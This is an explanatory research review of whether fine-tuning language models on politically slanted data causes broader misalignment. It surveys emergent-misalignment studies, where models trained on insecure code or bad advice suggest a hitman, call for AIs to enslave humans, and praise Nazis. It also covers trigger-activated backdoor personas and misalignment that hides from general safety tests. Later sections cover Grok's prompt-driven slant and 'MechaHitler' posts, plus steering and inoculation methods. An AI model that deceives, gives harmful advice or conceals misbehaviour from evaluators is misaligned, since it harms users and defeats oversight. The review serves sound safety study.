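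Sakhawat and colleagues found that the Compass's social axis mostly tracks cultural progressivism. The model trained on the tweets may therefore have scored as more "authoritarian" because it became more conservative about sex and religion, without becoming more supportive of state power.

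## Can a slant turn into broader misbehaviour?

Most of the spread described so far stayed within politics. A model trained on conservative economics became more conservative about crime, which may be unwelcome but is fairly easy to understand. It would be worse if political training made a model deceive its users or give them dangerous medical advice. Training on flawed code can have effects like these, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Whether training on political opinions could do the same depends partly on why training on flawed code does.

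### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. None of the requests mentioned security, and every answer was a piece of code with a security hole and no comment. One request was for a function that copies a file. The code in the answer copies the file and then gives every user of the computer permission to change it.

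After this training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected. It also behaved differently outside programming. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm and coherence. Of the coherent answers, 20% were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The trained model suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband, said that AIs should enslave humans, and praised Nazi ideology.

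Betley and colleagues trained three control models. The first learned from secure code and the second from data that taught it to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code as the original model, but in its examples the user asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. None of the three became misaligned in the way the original model had. The third control is the most informative, because only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed. The researchers therefore suspect that the model's behaviour depends on the intent implied by the training examples.

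The control model that learned to comply with harmful requests also shows that emergent misalignment is more than a loss of caution. It didn't volunteer malicious answers to innocent questions, whereas the insecure-code model typically refused harmful requests but did volunteer such answers.

### How common is it?

The effect varies a lot between models. It was nearly absent in the weaker OpenAI models that Betley and colleagues tested, but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers, so they had a good model for detecting emergent misalignment if political data cause it.

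Among open models, the clearest early case was a version of Qwen made for programming, but only 6% of its answers were misaligned and only 69% were coherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code in the training data with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Their best models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. All nine models they tried, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned to some extent. For the model trained on sports advice, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport.

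A reader commenting on the researchers' post objected that the new training data were much closer to the test than code was. The data and the test both consisted largely of people asking for advice, so the models didn't have to generalise as far. The researchers replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending murder is still a big jump. Both points seem right. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, later trained models on the same content in two formats, and the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice format.

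*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could avoid the problem. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful about early stopping, because their Qwen model was still getting better at the task when misalignment appeared. Both could be right if the usefulness of early stopping depends on how well the developer needs the model to learn the task.

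The broadest comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who trained eight open models on 13 flawed datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. If a model shows a behaviour in a share r of its answers before training and r′ afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

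so a score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. These are the averages over all the datasets and behaviours for four of the models:

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 |

The two newest models in the study, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least, but this doesn't establish that newer models are immune. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the LoRA training left untouched many of its parts that combine information across tokens. Ministral's high score is also uncertain, because the model lost nearly seven points on tests of skill and some of its bad answers may simply be mistakes.

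Deception increased in every model, though only trivially in Qwen3.8, and was the largest shift for nine of the 13 datasets. The original eight questions can miss such shifts. The insecure-code dataset averaged 0.00 on those questions across the eight models, although it had increased discrimination by 0.18 on the scale above.

### Training data that look harmless

Training can change a model's behaviour broadly even when no single example is harmful. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, tested this with small datasets. One has 208 examples of outdated bird names, and training on it changed the identity that the model adopted on other subjects. Another has 90 examples that together imply the persona of Adolf Hitler, which the model adopts when its prompt contains a trigger. Domingues and colleagues treat these results as related to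 emergent misalignment but possibly distinct from it, since a model that takes on the wrong identity isn't necessarily harmful.

The same idea applies to political data. A developer who checks a slanted dataset one answer at a time could approve every answer and still miss what the answers together imply about their author.

Training a model on odd tastes can also make it slightly misaligned. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, trained models on unpopular aesthetic preferences and on scatological answers. Of the coherent responses, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned. These rates are similar to the 4.0% that other researchers had found after training on flawed code, but they are low enough that a few questions or a lenient judge could change them substantially.

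### The model may take on a character

The most influential explanation is based on the many voices a model learns to write in during pretraining, including those of villains, comedians and professors. Post-training makes one of these, the helpful assistant, the default. A helpful assistant would not write insecure code without a warning, so training a model on such code may strengthen a different voice, along with everything else that voice tends to say.

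A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model starts with three possible speakers: a helpful assistant with a weight of 98%, a malicious one with 1%, and a conservative professor with 1%. Each training example changes the weights in proportion to how likely each speaker was to produce it:

$$w_k' = \frac{w_k\,p(y\mid k)}{\sum_j w_j\,p(y\mid j)}$$

where w is a speaker's weight and p(y | k) is the probability that speaker k would write the answer y. If the malicious speaker has a 40% chance of writing a given piece of insecure code and the other two have a 1% chance, the malicious speaker's weight rises to 29% after one example and 94% after two.

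Now suppose the examples are right-leaning economics answers, which the professor would write 90% of the time and each of the other two would write 10% of the time. After three examples, the professor's weight is 88% and the malicious speaker's is about 0.1%. The numbers are invented and fine-tuning doesn't literally work like this, but the calculation illustrates why a political slant and flawed code could have different effects even if both work through the same process.

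Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million. They looked for the features that became more active after training on bad advice, then tested whether these features actually affected behaviour by adding them to the model's activity:

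$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here h is the activity in one layer, d is the direction that belongs to a feature, and α sets how strongly to push.

The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several other important features were related to sarcasm. A more direct hint came from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning after training that rewarded bad answers.

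Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

If this explanation is right, a model trained towards a political slant will also take on the other views of whoever seems to have written the answers, and should become harmful only if that person seems harmful. The economics results fit this quite well. Graham and colleagues noticed that the model trained on right-leaning academic answers went along with race science when a question presented it academically, but resisted conspiracy theories. A professor with far-right sympathies might behave like that, while a generally malicious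 person would probably accept both.

### Is it really a character?

Li and colleagues dispute this explanation. If training gave a model an evil character, they argue, the model should be about equally evil on every subject. They used the model's internal activity before the training to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data. After training, the models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to that data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

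The researchers then used a system prompt to tell ordinary models to be evil, and the average correlation shrank to almost zero (−0.08). They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting a persona. But the models varied widely. For Olmo 3.1, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after training, while for Gemma 3 it was +0.69 with the prompt. The comparison shows that distance matters after training, but it is weak evidence against the persona explanation, since a model could take on a character more fully in some contexts than in others.

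Another result from the same paper is harder to reconcile with a single evil character. Models trained on bad medical advice and on insecure code had different internal directions for misalignment. In the Olmo 3.1 model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%. There may be several kinds of bad character, or these models may be less unified than the word "character" suggests.

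*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. This might help explain why models such as Terry's gave scattered and contradictory political ratings after training on sports teams.

If distance matters in politics too, a slant should weaken on subjects further from the training topic. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found this pattern for political conversations (see the previous section). Harm unrelated to politics would then be the least likely effect, since questions about medicine or computer security are far from questions about taxes.

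### A broad change may be easier to learn

The persona explanation doesn't account for why a model trained only on bad medical advice doesn't learn to give bad advice only about medicine. To learn that, the model has to change its answers to medical questions while keeping its other answers the same, and nothing in the training data rewards it for keeping them the same. A model that gives bad advice about everything fits the medical examples just as well, and it doesn't need to learn to tell medical questions from other questions.

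Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that the general change is easier for a model to learn than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied how the learning rate rises and falls during training, hoping to find a model that fitted the flawed data equally well but was less harmful elsewhere. None of their schedules gave a large improvement on their bigger sets of test questions, though they note that they may not have searched widely enough.

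Applied to politics, this account predicts that a model will become conservative in general more readily than it becomes conservative about economics alone. Graham and colleagues found this across ten subjects. The account would also explain why mixing in generic examples reduced the spread, since those examples train the model to keep its other answers unchanged. It predicts that whatever the model learns will tend to be broad, but not that it will be harmful, because the broad version of a conservative economics answer is presumably a conservative outlook rather than a wish to hurt people.

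### Training may wear away earlier safeguards

A third possibility, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for, is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training, so that behaviour suppressed by post-training comes back. If so, training on data with any slant, or none, could make a model more extreme.

Losing safety training can't be the whole explanation of the insecure-code effect. Betley and colleagues also trained a Qwen base model, which had no safety training, and it became misaligned too. It gave misaligned answers more often than the instruct version, but they had to put the questions inside a programming task, which makes the exact rates unreliable. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before training on bad advice, it had a misalignment score of 7%, all in a few narrow areas. Afterwards,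 it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training.

Domingues and colleagues' controls support the same conclusion. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. If fine-tuning alone caused the erosion, these models should have shown it too.

Yet erosion may explain some of the extreme political answers in the previous section. Even balanced economics data made GPT-4.1 more likely to go along with leading prompts from either side, which wouldn't happen if the model had taken on a new character with a political slant.

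If *The Neutral Mask* is right that alignment training leaves a partisan structure intact under a neutral surface, erosion could also uncover opinions the model already had. Balanced training should then have produced a clear political lean, but it moved GPT-4.1 only slightly to the right, so there is little sign of this so far.

### Opinion, extremism and harm

An ordinary conservative or progressive view is not misalignment. Suppose someone trains a model to oppose immigration, as in the example from the first section. If it also starts to oppose a carbon tax, its slant has spread to another issue, but millions of people hold both views. If it describes immigrants as inferior people, it has become extreme. If it recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol for a child's fever, it has become harmful in a way unrelated to politics. Only this last case closely resembles what happened to the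 insecure-code models.

The categories overlap, because support for political violence is extreme and also meets Wang and colleagues' definition of misalignment, which includes promoting illegal or unethical acts. An extreme answer doesn't prove that the training data had a political slant, since GPT-4o praised Nazi ideology after being fine-tuned only on insecure code. For the same reason, Grok's posts praising Hitler in July 2025 don't by themselves show how xAI had trained it.

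The usual tests can miss these distinctions. Betley and colleagues ask eight questions, one of which is about gender roles, and Wang and colleagues use 44 prompts, including "What are your political beliefs?" A judge model could easily mark a very traditional answer about gender roles as misaligned. If a politically slanted model always gave such an answer to that question and gave no misaligned answers to the other seven, that one opinion would give it a misalignment rate of 12.5%, more than half the rate of the insecure-code model.

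Researchers could avoid this by reporting each question separately or by leaving out the political ones. Domingues and colleagues already remove test items from the same subject area as the training data. For a political dataset, they might also need to remove some of their discrimination items, because a disagreement about affirmative action, for example, could be mistaken for a change in how the model treats people.

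### What happens when the training data are political?

Few experiments have tested politically tuned models for deception, harmful advice or factual errors. The most direct evidence again comes from Graham and colleagues. Their economics models kept their maths skills, but the one trained on right-leaning business advice became worse at challenging dangerous delusions.

The slant may not have caused this apparent harm outside politics. In the same study, training on marketing copy for dietary supplements also lowered the score for pushing back, to 0.59. That drop was about two-thirds as large as the one after training on the business advice. The supplement answers weren't political, and every claim in them had some research behind it. Training a model to sound like a confident commercial adviser may be enough to make it less willing to contradict people.

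Deception is the most obvious gap. It increased more consistently than any other behaviour in the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, and a political slant gives a model many opportunities to deceive, such as by hiding a strong counterargument or inventing a statistic. The benchmark's collection includes two sets of about 13,000 flawed answers about political opinions, along with better answers to the same prompts. These sets wouldn't settle the question, though, because flawed answers are different from competent answers that happen to be conservative or progressive.

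The accuracy of the training data may matter more than its politics. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers in health, law, finance and five other fields. The incorrect answers caused misalignment in every field, while the correct ones caused none. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When good and bad data were mixed, 25% bad data was enough to cause mild misalignment for health advice, compared with 75% for code. The toxic persona feature became more active when as little as 5% of the data was bad.

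Partisan writing often contains subtle errors, such as a misleading crime figure or a made-up quotation, so training a model on a large amount of it could cause some emergent misalignment even if the data contains no extreme opinions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) makes this more plausible by arguing that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment. A claim about the level of crime can contradict what the model learned in pretraining, whereas the opinion that crime deserves longer sentences can at most go against the model's usual stance.

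A fairly cheap experiment could separate the effect of political slant from the effect of factual errors. Researchers could write answers to the same few thousand political questions in four versions (left-leaning and right-leaning, each with and without subtle errors), plus a balanced, accurate version as a control. They would then train a model on each version and test it for deception and for bad advice on non-political subjects. If slant alone were enough to cause broader misbehaviour, the models trained on accurate but slanted answers would do worse than the control. If errors were the cause, the two models trained on them would do worse, whichever way they leaned. Evidence from other fields makes the second result more likely, but it doesn't justify much confidence.

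The test would have to include prompts that resemble the training data, because general tests can miss misalignment. In the study by Wang and colleagues, training on about 120 examples of secure code almost completely stopped the insecure-code model from giving misaligned answers to the study's questions. But *Knowingly Wrong* describes later work in which diluting the flawed data, or training on benign data afterwards, only hid the problem from general tests. The models still misbehaved when a prompt looked like the original training examples. A politically tuned model could likewise pass a general safety test and still give deceptive answers when a user asks about immigration.

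## What do politically slanted commercial chatbots show?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the training data and knew what else had changed. Outsiders know much less about a commercial chatbot, because its developer can change the weights, the system prompt and the search tools in the same week without announcing any of it. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the most useful case because Musk has said he wants its politics to change and xAI has published some of its prompts. Its history could suggest either that slanting a chatbot fails or backfires, or that it works if the owner keeps trying.

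### What Musk wanted and what xAI changed

Musk has advertised Grok as the most "based" chatbot, meaning the one least compromised by liberal dogma, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. But Grok has often given answers that he and his fans considered "woke".

The first known political changes to Grok in 2025 were to its system prompt, and xAI disowned them. In February, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and, according to Neowin, published Grok's prompts on GitHub in response.

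In June, Grok wrote in reply to a user on the social network X that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In early July, xAI officially added instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and, in words quoted by PolitiFact, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Users soon noticed a shift to the right. Fortune (2025) described an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

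Musk also objected when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. According to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), he said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. The speed of the change suggests an edit to the prompt, although a small round of fine-tuning could also be done overnight.

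On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The improvements might have included training, but the published evidence is about prompts. xAI also owns Grokipedia, the encyclopedia used in the Qwen experiment, but it is unknown whether xAI has used it to shift Grok's politics.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that feeds instructions to the chatbot. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update had accidentally restored some old instructions and was live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it read, even extremist ones. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant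 to user prompts".

Outsiders can't fully check this account. Simon Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", was missing from the prompt history that xAI had published to restore trust. The official instruction to make politically incorrect claims was also new that week, so it may have contributed.

xAI also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by Wccftech. That is too strong. A prompt works only through the model's weights, and a model with sturdier safety training might have refused to praise Hitler whatever tone it had been told to adopt. Emergent misalignment can produce similar statements, but xAI's account gives no support to that explanation. The incident is good evidence that prompts can go badly wrong and poor evidence about what political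 training does.

Grok 4 was released the next day. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that it often looked up Musk's views before answering, for instance when asked whether people should colonise Mars. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but identified xAI as its maker and so searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis". A chatbot can evidently repeat its owner's opinions without being trained on them, as long as it can identify the owner and search the web.

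### Replaying the old prompts

The New York Times tested the prompts separately. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, which lets programmers connect to a model directly, and supplied the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

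One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when given the May 16 prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). The reported instructions told Grok to distrust the media and to be blunt but didn't mention any policies, which may be why they didn't move every answer the same way.

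The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is the best evidence that most of the public chatbot's distinctive slant in mid-2025 came from its prompt. But the reporters probably ran all the old prompts on one current model, in which case they couldn't have detected any change xAI made to the weights between May and July.

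### Other tests placed Grok on the left

Some evidence from later in 2025 points the other way. Researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers, according to Stanford GSB. *AI's Political Architecture*, written by one of the researchers and published by Free Systems, reports that the raters judged Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer. In November, the conservative outlet PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok was recommending Democrats when users showed it sample ballots. The complaint is based on a few screenshots, so it shows only that Grok sometimes did this.

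Results were still mixed in the first half of 2026. Grok 4.1 was the only model that Khetan and Khetan placed to the right of centre, but The Decoder reported that even Grok 4.3 skewed left more often than not in the Washington Post's June test.

### Swedish writing tasks

The largest 2026 study comparing Grok with its competitors comes from Sweden, which held a parliamentary election in September. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from Swedish voting advice websites, with 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces and speeches. Each combination came in neutral, positive and negative versions. In July and August, they gave every version to six models, which produced 148,302 texts.

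Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each text into one of five classes, from 1 (only arguments for the proposal) to 5 (only arguments against), or marked it as a refusal. A model's position on a proposal is

$$b=\frac{2n_1+n_2-n_4-2n_5}{n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4+n_5}$$

where each n is the number of texts in that class. The result runs from −2 (full opposition) to +2 (full support). On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts in class 1, one in class 2, 25 in class 3, 17 in class 4 and 20 in class 5. That makes −34 divided by 74, or −0.46.

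These are some of the proposals on which Grok differed most from the others under the neutral wording:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
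| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

The first three rows could partly reflect a habit of agreeing. Grok wrote one-sidedly supportive texts more often than any other model, and because all three proposals are restrictive, a model that agrees more often looks more conservative. The prompts may have encouraged agreement. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites support, and no model mostly opposed any proposal under the neutral wording.

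The last two rows are harder to explain away. They point in opposite political directions, and Grok took the more conservative position on both, which meant opposing one proposal and supporting the other. It is fairly convincing evidence that Grok 4.3 differed from its competitors on gender, and it makes a real difference on migration and crime more likely too. (Two people were due to check a sample of Gemini's labels by hand, but they had not finished when the paper came out.)

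Chalmers University of Technology announced the study under the title *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), but the comparison with political parties is weak support for that claim. The study codes each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would be between 1 and 2 points away from every party. All the distances in the study fall between 1.45 and 1.92. Grok was about equally close to the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates, and no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

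Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's results to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. The match is suggestive, but the researchers studied the texts without access to xAI's training data, so they could not determine how xAI achieved it.

### Who should I vote for?

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in each race. It told the models to give one name and not to hedge. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%. TechCrunch reported the results on October 24, and Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises its report.

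Those percentages leave out the refusals. Working from Convovo's public data, 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, gives counts for the 479 races in the main sample. Convovo asked about every race three times with web search switched on:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

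GPT named the Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok named the Republican in 66% of its own. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models were not just naming the likely winner.

The two models also used different sources. Grok's searches brought up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) notes that some of GPT's sources have content partnerships with OpenAI. GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for their positions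 on immigration, taxes, energy and crime.

Convovo then switched search off. In a pilot with 30 races, GPT chose the Democrat 24 times, chose a Republican once and refused five times, so its preference hardly changed. Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three. A larger run covered all 479 races and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Missing names and parties therefore can't explain most of Grok's refusals, though it may still have had little other information about the candidates.

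Parikh concludes that GPT's choice is largely already in the weights, while Grok's depends on its search terms and sources. The numbers for GPT fit that conclusion. But Grok writes its own search terms, so the effects of its weights and its searches can't be separated so sharply. Its training may be why it looks up crime and immigration and then relies on a Christian voter guide. The refusals don't show that Grok's weights are neutral either, since a model may decline to choose because of its training or its instructions.

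Grok may have received hidden instructions. Convovo supplied no system prompt, but every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. These might be only directions for using the search tool, or they might include instructions on which sources to trust.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI objected that the study used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer apps for both models did refuse Convovo's question. Parikh says he got around the refusals with simple prompts and received similar recommendations, but an ordinary user might not try.

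Evidence from real accounts mostly supports OpenAI on this point. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 Americans who asked their own ChatGPT accounts election questions in the last days before the vote. Two judge models found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers.

The researchers did find a subtler slant when participants asked each question with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift. But it adds another complication for chatbot auditors, because the political lean depends a little on who is asking.

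So the 97% figure is a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users saw before the election. It does describe what the API can return when a question forces an answer, which matters to companies that build products on it.

### What outsiders can infer about training

A product's answer to a given question depends on its weights W, its instructions P and the pages R that it retrieves. Comparing two releases of Grok measures

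$$f(W_1,P_1,R_1)-f(W_0,P_0,R_0)$$

but the effect of training is

$$f(W_1,P,R)-f(W_0,P,R)$$

with the same instructions and pages on both sides. The Times came close to isolating P, and Convovo's test without search removed R. Neither isolated W. Researchers could compare Qwen's base model with its chat version when they found its shift towards China, whereas the studies of Grok only had access to the finished product.

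Retrieval can also hide differences between companies. Miyazaki and Hall found that models including Grok 4.1 Fast, whose developer is supposedly conservative, steered left-leaning Japanese voters to the Communist Party. According to Stanford APARC, the researchers attribute this partly to which sources AI systems can access.

Of the two readings of Grok's history, the one that sees failure rests mainly on evidence from 2025: the Hitler posts, the answers that moved left, and the raters who judged Grok the most left-wing model. But the documented changes that year were to prompts. They show that a vague instruction is a clumsy way to change a model's politics, and they don't settle whether training would work better. The Swedish results and the 952 Republican picks also make it hard to maintain, by late 2026, that Grok can't be moved to the right.

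The argument that xAI eventually succeeded depends on Grok having moved steadily right as xAI kept working on it. The tests don't establish that, because nobody ran the same one on every version. Grok 4.3 skewed left in the Washington Post's test but looked conservative compared with its competitors in a test in Sweden, though the two tests were only weeks apart. Some of the apparent change over time may therefore come from differences between the tests.

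Convovo's results also give a reason not to infer intention from a lopsided score. GPT's picks were even more one-sided than Grok's, although OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default. If GPT's 97% preference for Democrats can arise without anyone intending it, Grok's 92% preference for Republicans doesn't prove that xAI trained for it. Musk's statements make intention much more likely in Grok's case, but they are separate evidence. The public record shows at most that xAI's prompts changed some of Grok's answers in 2025 and that, by late 2026, something in the combination of weights, hidden instructions and search made it favour Republicans when forced to choose.

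Two fairly cheap experiments would narrow down the possible causes of Grok's answers. Researchers could save the pages that each model found in Convovo's study and give both sets to each model with search turned off. If Grok still chose Republicans after reading GPT's pages, the sources couldn't be the main cause. Researchers could also ask Grok 4.7 the Times's 41 questions without a system prompt. In 2025, Grok's answers under that condition were close to ChatGPT's, so a clear move to the right would suggest that xAI had changed the weights, unless the 1,240 hidden tokens caused it.

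## How much control do developers have over a model's opinions?

Unlike the outsiders who studied Grok, a developer knows what changed between two versions of its model and can retrain it as often as it can afford to. Developers can change a stance fairly easily, since a few hundred slanted answers can be enough, but keeping the change from spreading to other topics is much harder. Freezing neurons and mixing in unrelated data each removed only part of this spread, so developers may need other tools. Researchers built most of these tools to stop models from becoming malicious or flattering, and the results may not carry over fully to politics.

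### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, researchers can find one from a plain description of the trait. They compare the model's average activity h in answers that show the trait and answers that don't:

$$v=\bar{h}_{\text{trait}}-\bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

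Subtracting a trait's vector v while the model is writing suppresses the trait. *Persona Vectors* by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describes preventative steering, in which the developer adds v while the model trains on flawed data and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, training shifts the weights less toward it.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked what else the steering changes. They trained three open models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), then measured how often harmful requests from a standard test succeeded. Without steering, the trained models showed the trait at rates of 89–100%.

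| Training data and model | Attacks that succeed, no steering | Attacks that succeed, strongest steering | Trait left, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
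| Sycophancy, Qwen 2.5 14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Steering against hallucination changed the models' refusals far more than it changed hallucination. The change was an improvement, probably because the hallucination data had damaged the refusals in the first place. But other results were worse. On a second safety test, the larger Qwen model complied with 59% of unsafe requests after steering against sycophancy, up from 42%. Scores on MMLU, the knowledge test, moved by at most 2.1 points as the steering got stronger, so a developer who checked only skill would have missed all of this. (Each figure comes from a single training run.)

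Side effects are also common when developers steer a finished model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, though the paper's forecasting method did much better. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that no steering method beat ordinary prompting after accounting for a broad range of side effects.

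*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also shifted models' political leanings, in several languages, by adjusting parts of the models as they ran. A developer could therefore try adding a general "conservative" vector while training a model to oppose immigration, hoping the model learns only the stance on immigration. But the vector might also supply that stance, in which case the model may not learn it either.

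### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting uses the same idea but needs no access to the model's internal activity. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. But when they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model answered in English and still often used capitals.

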